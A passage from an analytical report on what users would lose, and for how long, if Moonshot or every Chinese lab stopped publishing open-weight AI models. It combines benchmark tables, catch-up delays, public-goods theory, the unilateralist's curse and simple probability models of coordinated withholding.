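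The same Stanford table also lists Intelligence Index scores, on which both the leader and the best non-Chinese alternative are different. Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking led with 66, followed by Alibaba's best Qwen3 models with 62 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b with 59. The top score would have fallen by four points if Moonshot had withdrawn and by seven if every Chinese lab had. OpenAI's model would then have led, since Mistral Large 3 scored only 40.

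### November and December 2026

In November, Moonshot's withdrawal would have lowered the best open-model score on version 5 of the index from 46 to 32, the score of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM-5.3. If DeepSeek and Z.ai had stopped too, the best score would have fallen only about one more point, to the 31 scored by Inkling 2 Small, an open model from the US startup Thinking Machines.

Amazon's release of Ergo on 1 December changed the calculation. Amazon (2026) didn't include a version 5 score in its launch post, but it published results for four of the nine tests, which carry 45% of the weight and allow a rough estimate. The index converts the Elo rating from AA-Briefcase, a test of office work, by subtracting 500 and dividing by 2,000 (Raschka, 2026, *AA Intelligence Index*). The other three results are percentages.

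| Test and its weight | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Ergo | GLM-5.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AA-Briefcase, 15% | 1672 | 1615 | 1498 |
| Terminal-Bench-Science, 15% | 35.7% | 21.3% | 5.7% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0, 10% | 63.3% | 46.2% | 36.9% |
| AutomationBench-AA, 5% | 73.3% | 70.0% | 62.2% |
| Index points from these four tests | 24.1 | 19.7 | 15.1 |

Ergo earns about 4.5 points less than Kimi K3.1 Pro on these tests and 4.5 more than GLM-5.3. If it also falls between them on the other five tests, its total is between 36.5 and 41.5. Even if it only matched Mistral Large 4, a weaker model, on those five, it would score about 33 and still be the second-best open model. Amazon ran some of the tests itself, so the estimate could be a few points too high.

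The next table compares the losses with and without Ergo.

| Labs that stop | Best remaining model without Ergo | Loss without Ergo | Estimated loss with Ergo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM-5.3, 32 | 14 | 4.5 to 9.5 |
| Moonshot, DeepSeek and Z.ai | Inkling 2 Small, 31 | About 15 | 4.5 to 9.5 |
| All Chinese labs | Inkling 2 Small, 31 | 15 | 4.5 to 9.5 |
| All Chinese labs, Amazon and Thinking Machines | Mistral Large 4, 26 | 20 | 20 |

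In December 2026, the immediate loss would be the same whether Moonshot stopped alone or every Chinese lab stopped, because the second-best open model is probably American. In April, losing one leading lab would have mattered less. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 and Xiaomi's MiMo V2.5 Pro shared the lead on 30 April with 54 points, so the top score would have stayed the same if either lab had stopped. Losing every Chinese lab would probably have mattered more than in December, because Artificial Analysis found that the ten best open models were all Chinese.

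### Why 13 points can be less than four

The losses from the two dates are on different scales. A 13-point Elo difference means users prefer one model in about 52 of 100 comparisons. Thirteen points on the Intelligence Index is a large difference, because the index mostly averages the percentage of difficult tasks a model completes. The votes measure whether people notice a change in everyday use, while the index measures which hard tasks they could no longer do with an open model. Index scores from the two dates can't be compared either, because the tests have changed.

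The loss also depends on the task. A research group that automates its data analysis with Kimi would lose a lot by switching to DeepSeek's model, which Artificial Analysis found much weaker at scientific computing. A team that uses Kimi to repair existing software might lose nothing by making the same switch.

### Open models from outside China

Ergo comes closest to replacing Kimi K3.1 Pro for programming. On a private set of software tasks from Amazon's businesses, it solved 65.4%, compared with 58.6% for Kimi and 44.3% for GLM-5.3. It was also faster, at 14.3 minutes per task against 21.7, and about 10% cheaper. Amazon kept these tasks out of Ergo's training data but chose them from the kind of work it wanted the model to do. On public tests, Ergo usually scored between Kimi and GLM-5.3.

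Inkling 2 Small is a second American fallback. It scored only four points below Ergo in a ranking of agent tasks on 4 December, and it was stronger in general chat, according to EconoTimes' *Amazon’s Ergo Tops U.S. Open-Weight Agent Rankings at 1,108* (2026). Ergo's second place on the Intelligence Index is only an estimate, and the agent ranking put it fourth among open models.

Mistral, the main fallback by user votes in 2025, has fallen further behind the leader. In early October, Large 4 scored 38 on the older version of the index, behind open models from Xiaomi, Z.ai, Moonshot and DeepSeek (Downing, 2026, *Mistral’s new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests*). On version 5 it dropped to 25, level with Meta's Muse Spark Open (Le Fil IA, 2026, *Mistral Large 4 passe de 38 à 25 points*). Raschka recorded 26 a few days later. The model scored highest on knowledge work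 (40.6 out of 100) and lowest on science (13.0). Mistral could still matter to European organisations that want to avoid both US and Chinese suppliers, but its model scores about 20 points lower than Kimi.

Nvidia, OpenAI and Google publish useful open models, but none has one near the frontier. In Amazon's comparison, Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra solved none of the tasks in Terminal-Bench 4.0. It did much better on GDPval, which tests professional work, scoring 78.7 against Kimi's 89.0. It may therefore be good enough to write a report but not to run an agent on a computer. Google's Gemma 4 31B and Nvidia's smaller Nemotron 3 Super were the best non-Chinese open models in April, but neither was in the top ten. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b was the best US open model when it came out in August 2025. No released weights that Artificial Analysis had tested on version 5 by 27 October scored above 32, including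 any from these companies.

### How long other labs took to catch up

Since January 2025, another lab has usually matched the best open model within about ten weeks. The table uses both user votes and the index for 2025, but only the index after that.

| Leading open model | Weights out | First match from another lab | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | January 2025 | Kimi K2 by votes, Qwen3 and GLM-4.5 on the index, July 2025 | About 6 months |
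| DeepSeek R1-0528 | May 2025 | GLM-4.5 by votes, Qwen3 on the index, July 2025 | About 2 months |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | November 2025 | GLM-4.7, by January 2026 | About 2 months |
| GLM-5 | February 2026 | Kimi K2.6 and MiMo V2.5 Pro, April 2026 | About 10 weeks |
| Kimi K2.6 | April 2026 | MiMo V2.5 Pro | Less than a week |
| GLM-5.2 | June 2026 | Kimi K3, 27 July | About 40 days |
| Kimi K3 | 27 July 2026 | MiMo-V2.6-Pro, 21 September | 56 days |
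| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | 21 September 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro, 4 November | 44 days |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 4 November 2026 | None by 5 December | At least 31 days |

The result for Kimi K2 Thinking is the least certain, because the index changed in between. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* reported that GLM-4.7 led the open models on version 4.0, which replaced three older tests. The R1 delay could be shorter than six months, since the Stanford table lists only models that were still among the 25 most popular in December 2025.

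Kimi K3.1 Pro may keep its lead longer than its predecessors did, because rivals have more points to make up and Z.ai, the lab that has most often overtaken Moonshot, may be running late. According to a summary linked from EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026), GLM-5.5 is expected in November, but US limits on computing power could push it into 2027.

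Every lab that caught up was Chinese, so these delays apply only if some Chinese labs keep releasing open weights. Users would have waited longer for a model from a non-Chinese lab. On the Stanford table's index scores, gpt-oss-120b passed the original R1 in August 2025, more than six months after R1's release. By user votes, the first non-Chinese model to pass R1 was Mistral Large 3, more than ten months after R1's release.

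The wait was shorter in 2026. Kimi K3's weights came out on 27 July, and those of Ergo, a non-Chinese model, came out on 1 December. Ergo ranks above Kimi K3 on the Progress Index. Closed models had reached Kimi K3's level by late April but didn't reach Ergo's until June, with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. The wait for a non-Chinese open-weight equal to Kimi K3 was therefore at most 127 days, compared with 56 days for a Chinese one.

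### Two labs that pulled back

DeepSeek's slowdown in mid-2025 partly shows what would happen if one leading lab stopped. After R1-0528 in late May, its releases slowed and other labs caught up, as Interconnects noted. By 6 August, Alibaba's July version of Qwen3 scored 64 points with Artificial Analysis and R1-0528 scored 59, according to figures quoted by Willison (2025). The open frontier had risen by five points in just over two months without a new flagship from DeepSeek, the previous leader.

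But DeepSeek never announced that it would stop, and it was publishing again by August. Its rivals still had to compete with a free R1 and could expect a successor at any time. The episode is good evidence that other labs could take over the lead, but it doesn't show how they would behave if they expected DeepSeek to stay closed.

Meta pulled back further. By the spring of 2025 DeepSeek's V3 scored higher than any other open model, including Meta's Llama family. In September Qwen overtook Llama in total downloads on Hugging Face, and in December no Meta model was among the 25 open models that users liked best. Meta has since published Muse Spark Open, but it sells access to a stronger model, Muse Wonder, which led one of the document tests in version 5.

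Under the loss formula, Meta's retreat caused no loss because Meta was no longer the leader, but the retreat did remove a backup. In April 2026, the highest-ranked open model from outside China was below ten Chinese models. A Meta model that had kept pace would have given users who wanted a non-Chinese model a better option. Companies and researchers moved to Qwen during that time, so Meta would now have to win them back.

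Meta had fallen behind before it pulled back, and DeepSeek only slowed down, so neither case closely matches a lab like Moonshot closing its models while far ahead.

### How rivals might react

The main weakness of the loss and delay figures is that they assume the other labs would behave as before. A lab that publishes because a strong rival does may stop when the rival stops. Moonshot's first two models were closed, and according to Interconnects, its open releases came after R1. StepFun also moved to open releases at that time. If R1 had been closed, both labs might have stayed closed for longer, and fewer open models might have later caught up with DeepSeek.

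The same pressure may have produced the best American fallback, Amazon's Ergo. Caixin's *亚马逊发布1.1万亿参数开源模型 称比Kimi K3更有性价比* (2026) reports that growing competition among open models pushed Amazon to release Ergo's weights, after several years in which its closed models had made little impression. If every Chinese lab stopped, Amazon would face less competition from free models and might sell Ergo's successor only as a service, so Ergo can't be treated as a guaranteed fallback.

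If other Chinese labs stopped along with Moonshot, the delay would grow more than the loss in points. Without Ergo, the loss would have been 14 points if Moonshot had withdrawn in November, and only one point more if every other Chinese lab had withdrawn too. But users would then have had to wait for US and European labs to match Kimi K3, which would have taken about four months instead of eight weeks.

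A rival could also react by publishing more, because the leader's exit would leave it with the best open model. Amazon would gain attention for Ergo if Moonshot closed its next model, and it earns money from renting out servers whichever open model its customers run. Amazon also says customers have asked for weights they can run on their own hardware and train on their own data. That demand would remain after the Chinese labs stopped, but if Amazon released Ergo mainly to compete with Kimi and DeepSeek, its next model could be closed too.

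## How likely it is that every lab holds back

China would stop supplying new frontier-class weights only if every Chinese lab able to produce them held back at the same time. The chance of that depends less on the number of labs than on whether they decide independently. For example, if each lab has a 50% chance of withholding its weights, two labs that decide independently will both withhold 25% of the time, while six that always make the same decision will all withhold 50% of the time.

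### Goods that need one contributor and goods that need all

A public good is something everyone can use once it exists, such as a flood defence. How much of it people get usually depends on the sum of their contributions, but the economist Jack Hirshleifer pointed out in 1983 that it can depend on a single contribution. *Weak Links in the Theory of Weakest-Link Public Goods*, by Brooks, retells his main example, in which the inhabitants of a low-lying island called Anarchia each build a dyke along their own stretch of coast. The sea comes in over the lowest dyke, so the whole island's safety depends on the height of that one. Hirshleifer restated this in *From weakest-link to best-shot* (1985) as X = min xᵢ, where xᵢ is the height of person i's dyke and X is the protection everyone gets.

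Hirshleifer called this a weakest-link good. In a best-shot good, the amount provided equals the largest single contribution, X = max xᵢ. If ten teams look for a vaccine and one finds it, the failures of the other nine don't matter.

The open frontier is set by the best model that anyone has released, so one release is enough to undo every other lab's restraint. This makes open weights a best-shot good and withholding them a weakest-link good.

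Brooks's objection to the island example also applies here. A worried islander can build a dyke around all his land, including the inland side, and stay dry whatever his neighbours do. Similarly, a government that fears AI-assisted hacking can repair its own software, which helps even if some lab publishes the weights.

The distinction also affects how people behave. In experiments where players moved one after another, Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989, *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*) found, as theory predicted, that free riding (leaving others to contribute) was greatest for best-shot goods and least for weakest-link goods. A lab might likewise let a rival bear the cost of publishing. The comparison is imperfect because a lab that publishes also gains customers and a reputation that a free rider doesn't.

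### The unilateralist's curse

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) studies situations in which any one member of a group can take an action that affects everyone. In one example, scientists accidentally create an airborne form of HIV. Most think publication is too risky, but one disagrees and mentions the discovery at a conference.

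In their model, N agents all want what is best for everyone. An action has a true value V*, which nobody knows. Each agent's estimate is V* plus a random error, and each acts if its own estimate is above zero. If the action is in fact harmful and each agent has a probability p of wrongly thinking it beneficial, the probability that at least one agent acts is:

P = 1 − (1 − p)^N

Suppose V* is −1 and the errors are independent and normally distributed, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Each agent then has a 16% chance of making the mistake, and the chance that at least one acts is about 50% with four agents and 65% with six. The risk is this high even though no agent is biased towards acting, because the most optimistic agent can act alone.

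Leaving the decision to national law doesn't solve the problem if the action has effects abroad. Bostrom and colleagues point out that the country that views the action most favourably is then the most likely to allow it. If Washington stopped US labs from publishing weights but Beijing let Chinese labs continue, the availability of open weights would depend on Beijing.

The proposed remedy is for each agent to become more cautious as the number of others who could act grows, because an agent's decision matters only when everyone else has declined to act, and their refusal is evidence that the action is a bad idea. In one version of the model, an agent should act only if its estimate of the action's value is above 0.54 when there are two agents, and above 1 when there are four.

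One objection is that Chinese labs compete, rather than sharing a goal and differing only in judgement. MiniMax might agree with Moonshot about the dangers of a model and still publish it to win customers abroad. *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013), an earlier version of the paper, explains in a note that a selfish agent can make the wrong choice for society either because its interests differ from everyone else's or because it misjudges its own interests.

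The objection weakens the case for sharing evidence about risk more than it weakens the estimate of how likely every lab is to hold back. Such evidence could persuade a lab that had misjudged the risk, but not one that expected to profit anyway. Whatever a lab's reason for releasing, a single release is enough to make the weights available.

The curse also assumes that the action is harmful. If publishing a model does more good than harm, having several labs able to do it helps protect against one being too cautious. Bostrom and colleagues accept that many past unilateral acts now look like progress, and discuss Daniel Ellsberg's leak of the Pentagon Papers as a difficult case for their principle. An online reply, *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, emphasizes that concession. The probability that at least one lab publishes does not depend on who is right about the benefits.

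### A model of six labs

The same reasoning gives the chance that every Chinese lab holds back. Let n be the number of labs and q the probability that any one of them withholds the weights of its next flagship. If the labs decide independently, two of them both withhold with probability q × q, and all n withhold with probability qⁿ. This is the curse formula seen from the other side, with q in place of 1 − p. For six labs that are each as likely to withhold as to publish:

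0.5⁶ ≈ 1.6%

The inputs here and below are illustrative, not estimates. They show how the parts of the problem fit together.

The six labs have the same government, however. Let s be the probability that it orders all of them to withhold and they obey. If there is an order, every lab holds back. If there isn't, which has probability 1 − s, they decide for themselves as before. The total is:

P = s + (1 − s)qⁿ

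If s is 20%, the probability that every lab holds back is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.016, or about 21%. The possible order accounts for 20 of those 21 percentage points.

The result can be expressed as an effective number of independent labs, which is the number that would give the same probability P at the same q if no government order were possible. It equals log P / log q, which here is log 0.2125 / log 0.5, or about 2.2. Six labs under one government are therefore only as dependable as about 2.2 independent labs. This figure measures the risk that supply stops, whereas the HHI figures measure how concentrated use is.

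The labs' decisions can also be linked by something other than government, such as a shared investor. If the six labs acted as two groups, each making one decision for all its members, the chance that all held back would be 0.5², or 25%, even with no chance of a government order. With a 20% chance of an order as well, it would be 40%. This case is pessimistic because no shared investor is known to control the labs' releases.

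An order might also reach only some of the labs. If officials stopped three of the six, the other three would all hold back with probability 0.5³, or 12.5%. Using the same 20% chance of official action, the overall probability is:

0.2 × 0.125 + 0.8 × 0.016 ≈ 3.8%

If an order reaches three labs instead of six, the risk of a complete stop falls from 21% to under 4%. This assumes the order doesn't affect the other three. If it frightened them enough that each had an 80% chance of withholding, all three would hold back about half the time, and the risk of a complete stop would be 11%.

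### Which input matters most

The next table varies one input at a time from a baseline of six labs, a 50% chance that each lab withholds its weights, and a 20% chance of an order for all of them to withhold.

| Change | q | n | s | Chance that every lab holds back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 6 | 20% | 21.3% |
| Labs more willing to publish | 25% | 6 | 20% | 20.0% |
| Labs less willing to publish | 75% | 6 | 20% | 34.2% |
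| Half as many labs | 50% | 3 | 20% | 30.0% |
| Twice as many labs | 50% | 12 | 20% | 20.0% |
| Order half as likely | 50% | 6 | 10% | 11.4% |
| Order twice as likely | 50% | 6 | 40% | 40.9% |

Over these ranges, the chance of an order affects the risk most. Doubling the number of labs lowers the risk by about one percentage point, while halving the chance of an order lowers it by ten points and raises the effective number of labs from 2.2 to 3.1. The risk can't fall below the chance of an order, s, however many Chinese labs there are. With s at 20% and q at 50%, the effective number would be only 2.3 even with a hundred labs.

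The labs' own willingness matters more if most of them are already reluctant. Once q passes about 71%, raising it by one percentage point increases the chance that all six hold back by more than raising s by one point does. When q is 90%, that chance is 63%, and most of it comes from the labs' own decisions. A general loss of interest in open weights could therefore end the supply without any government order.

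New Chinese entrants don't much reduce the risk that every lab holds back. The Information's *China’s AI Model Race Is Just Getting More Crowded* describes three big companies from other parts of the tech industry that are building their own language models, and compares them to Epic Games, Apple and DoorDash doing the same. Even if two more labs reached the frontier, the risk would fall only from 21.3% to 20.3%.

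A lab outside China would lower the risk much more, because an order from Beijing wouldn't bind it. One foreign lab with a comparable model and a 50% chance of withholding it would halve the risk, to about 11%. If the foreign lab lost its main reason to publish because the Chinese labs had stopped, and its chance of withholding rose to 80%, the risk would still fall to 17%.

### Labs that differ in ability and willingness

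The formula treats the labs as equally capable, but they aren't, so the supply of the very best open model is much less secure than the supply of good ones. In November 2026 only Moonshot had released weights that scored 46 on version 5 of the Intelligence Index. At that level n is 1, and the chance that nobody publishes is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5, or 60%. At a score of 32, which DeepSeek and Z.ai had also reached, n is at least 3 and the chance is at most 30%.

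The labs also differ in how willing they are to publish. If three of them withhold 20% of the time and three withhold 80%, the average is still 50%, but the chance that all six hold back without an order falls from 1.6% to 0.4%, because a few very willing labs are enough to keep weights available.

The result is quite different if the labs' willingness to release rises and falls together. Suppose good and bad years are equally likely, and each lab withholds with a probability of 20% in good years and 80% in bad ones, such as after a slump in AI shares or a loss of chips. The average is again 50%, but the chance that all six hold back is now 13%. Common causes can therefore make the labs much less independent, even if nobody tells them what to do.

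A lab's willingness to release weights can change within months. On 3 August 2026 Alibaba promised to release the weights of its largest Qwen3.8 model the following week (Zhang, 2026, *Alibaba, MiniMax to open-source new AI models, lowering costs for global developers*), but in November it withheld those of Qwen4-Max. With only two decisions, it is hard to tell whether Alibaba's q is 50% or has risen close to 100%.

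The value of s is even harder to estimate, because Beijing isn't known to have blocked any major open release. The model's 20% is therefore a placeholder, and readers who think an order from Beijing is much more or less likely should change that number first.

### Decisions in sequence

The labs in the model also decide all at once, whereas real labs see what their rivals have done. Suppose the first lab withholds with probability 50%, and each later lab withholds with probability 70% if every lab before it has withheld, because it no longer faces competitive pressure to publish. The chance that all six withhold without an order is then 0.5 × 0.7⁵, or about 8%, which is five times the independent figure.

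Each refusal could instead make publishing more attractive to the remaining labs. If that lowered each remaining lab's chance of withholding to 30%, the chance that every lab withholds would be about 0.1%. This is plausible because the last open lab could win all the customers who insist on having weights, but no leading Chinese lab has yet had to choose after all the others had stopped releasing them.

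### Leaks, theft and weak enforcement

Weights can become public even if every lab decides to withhold them. If there is a 10% chance that somebody leaks a comparable model, the risk that none becomes available falls from 21% to 19%. Bostrom and colleagues describe a similar failure of secrecy in the late 1970s, when probably only four governments knew how a hydrogen bomb worked and none had disclosed it. Staff at the magazine The Progressive then pieced the mechanism together and published it.

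Theft differs from a leak because a thief may keep the weights private. A spy agency could then have a model that hospitals and small software companies could not get. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, models how long each group has to wait for a substitute. A group may have several routes to one, including theft, leaks, distillation and a rival's release. Each route j has a rate λⱼ, roughly its chance of success per unit of time, and if the routes are independent, the rates add up:

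λ = λ₁ + λ₂ + λ₃ + …

If substitutes arrive at a constant rate λ, the average wait for one is 1/λ, and the chance of having one by time t is 1 − e^(−λt). Commey's illustrative rates are 0.95 a year for sophisticated attackers and 0.70 for defenders, which give average waits of about 13 and 17 months. After a year of withholding, 61% of these attackers and 50% of defenders would have a substitute. Withholding takes nothing from an attacker who already has a substitute, and it may leave defenders with fewer tools.

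These rates don't settle whether release is better, because release also helps less skilled attackers who had no other route. Commey also notes that the model assumes there are no common shocks. If several of a defender's routes were releases by Chinese labs, an order from Beijing would close them all at once, and the wait could be much longer than calculated.

Enforcement could also fail. Suppose each of the six labs has a 10% chance of escaping an order, and a lab that escapes is equally likely to release or withhold. Under an order, each lab would then withhold with 95% probability, and all six would withhold 74% of the time. The overall chance that all six withhold would fall from 21% to 16%. Open defiance seems unlikely, though, because these firms depend on official approval for so much else.

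A gap in the rules is more plausible. For example, an order limited to models above the October draft's size threshold would leave some labs free to publish smaller models, much like the order that covers only three labs.

Labs can also hold back in part, as Moonshot did with Kimi K3.1 Pro's hacking data, but the probability model assumes that each lab either releases or refuses. If all six labs published strong general models with the hacking skills removed, the probability model would count six releases, even though none of the published models would have the ability that worries governments most.
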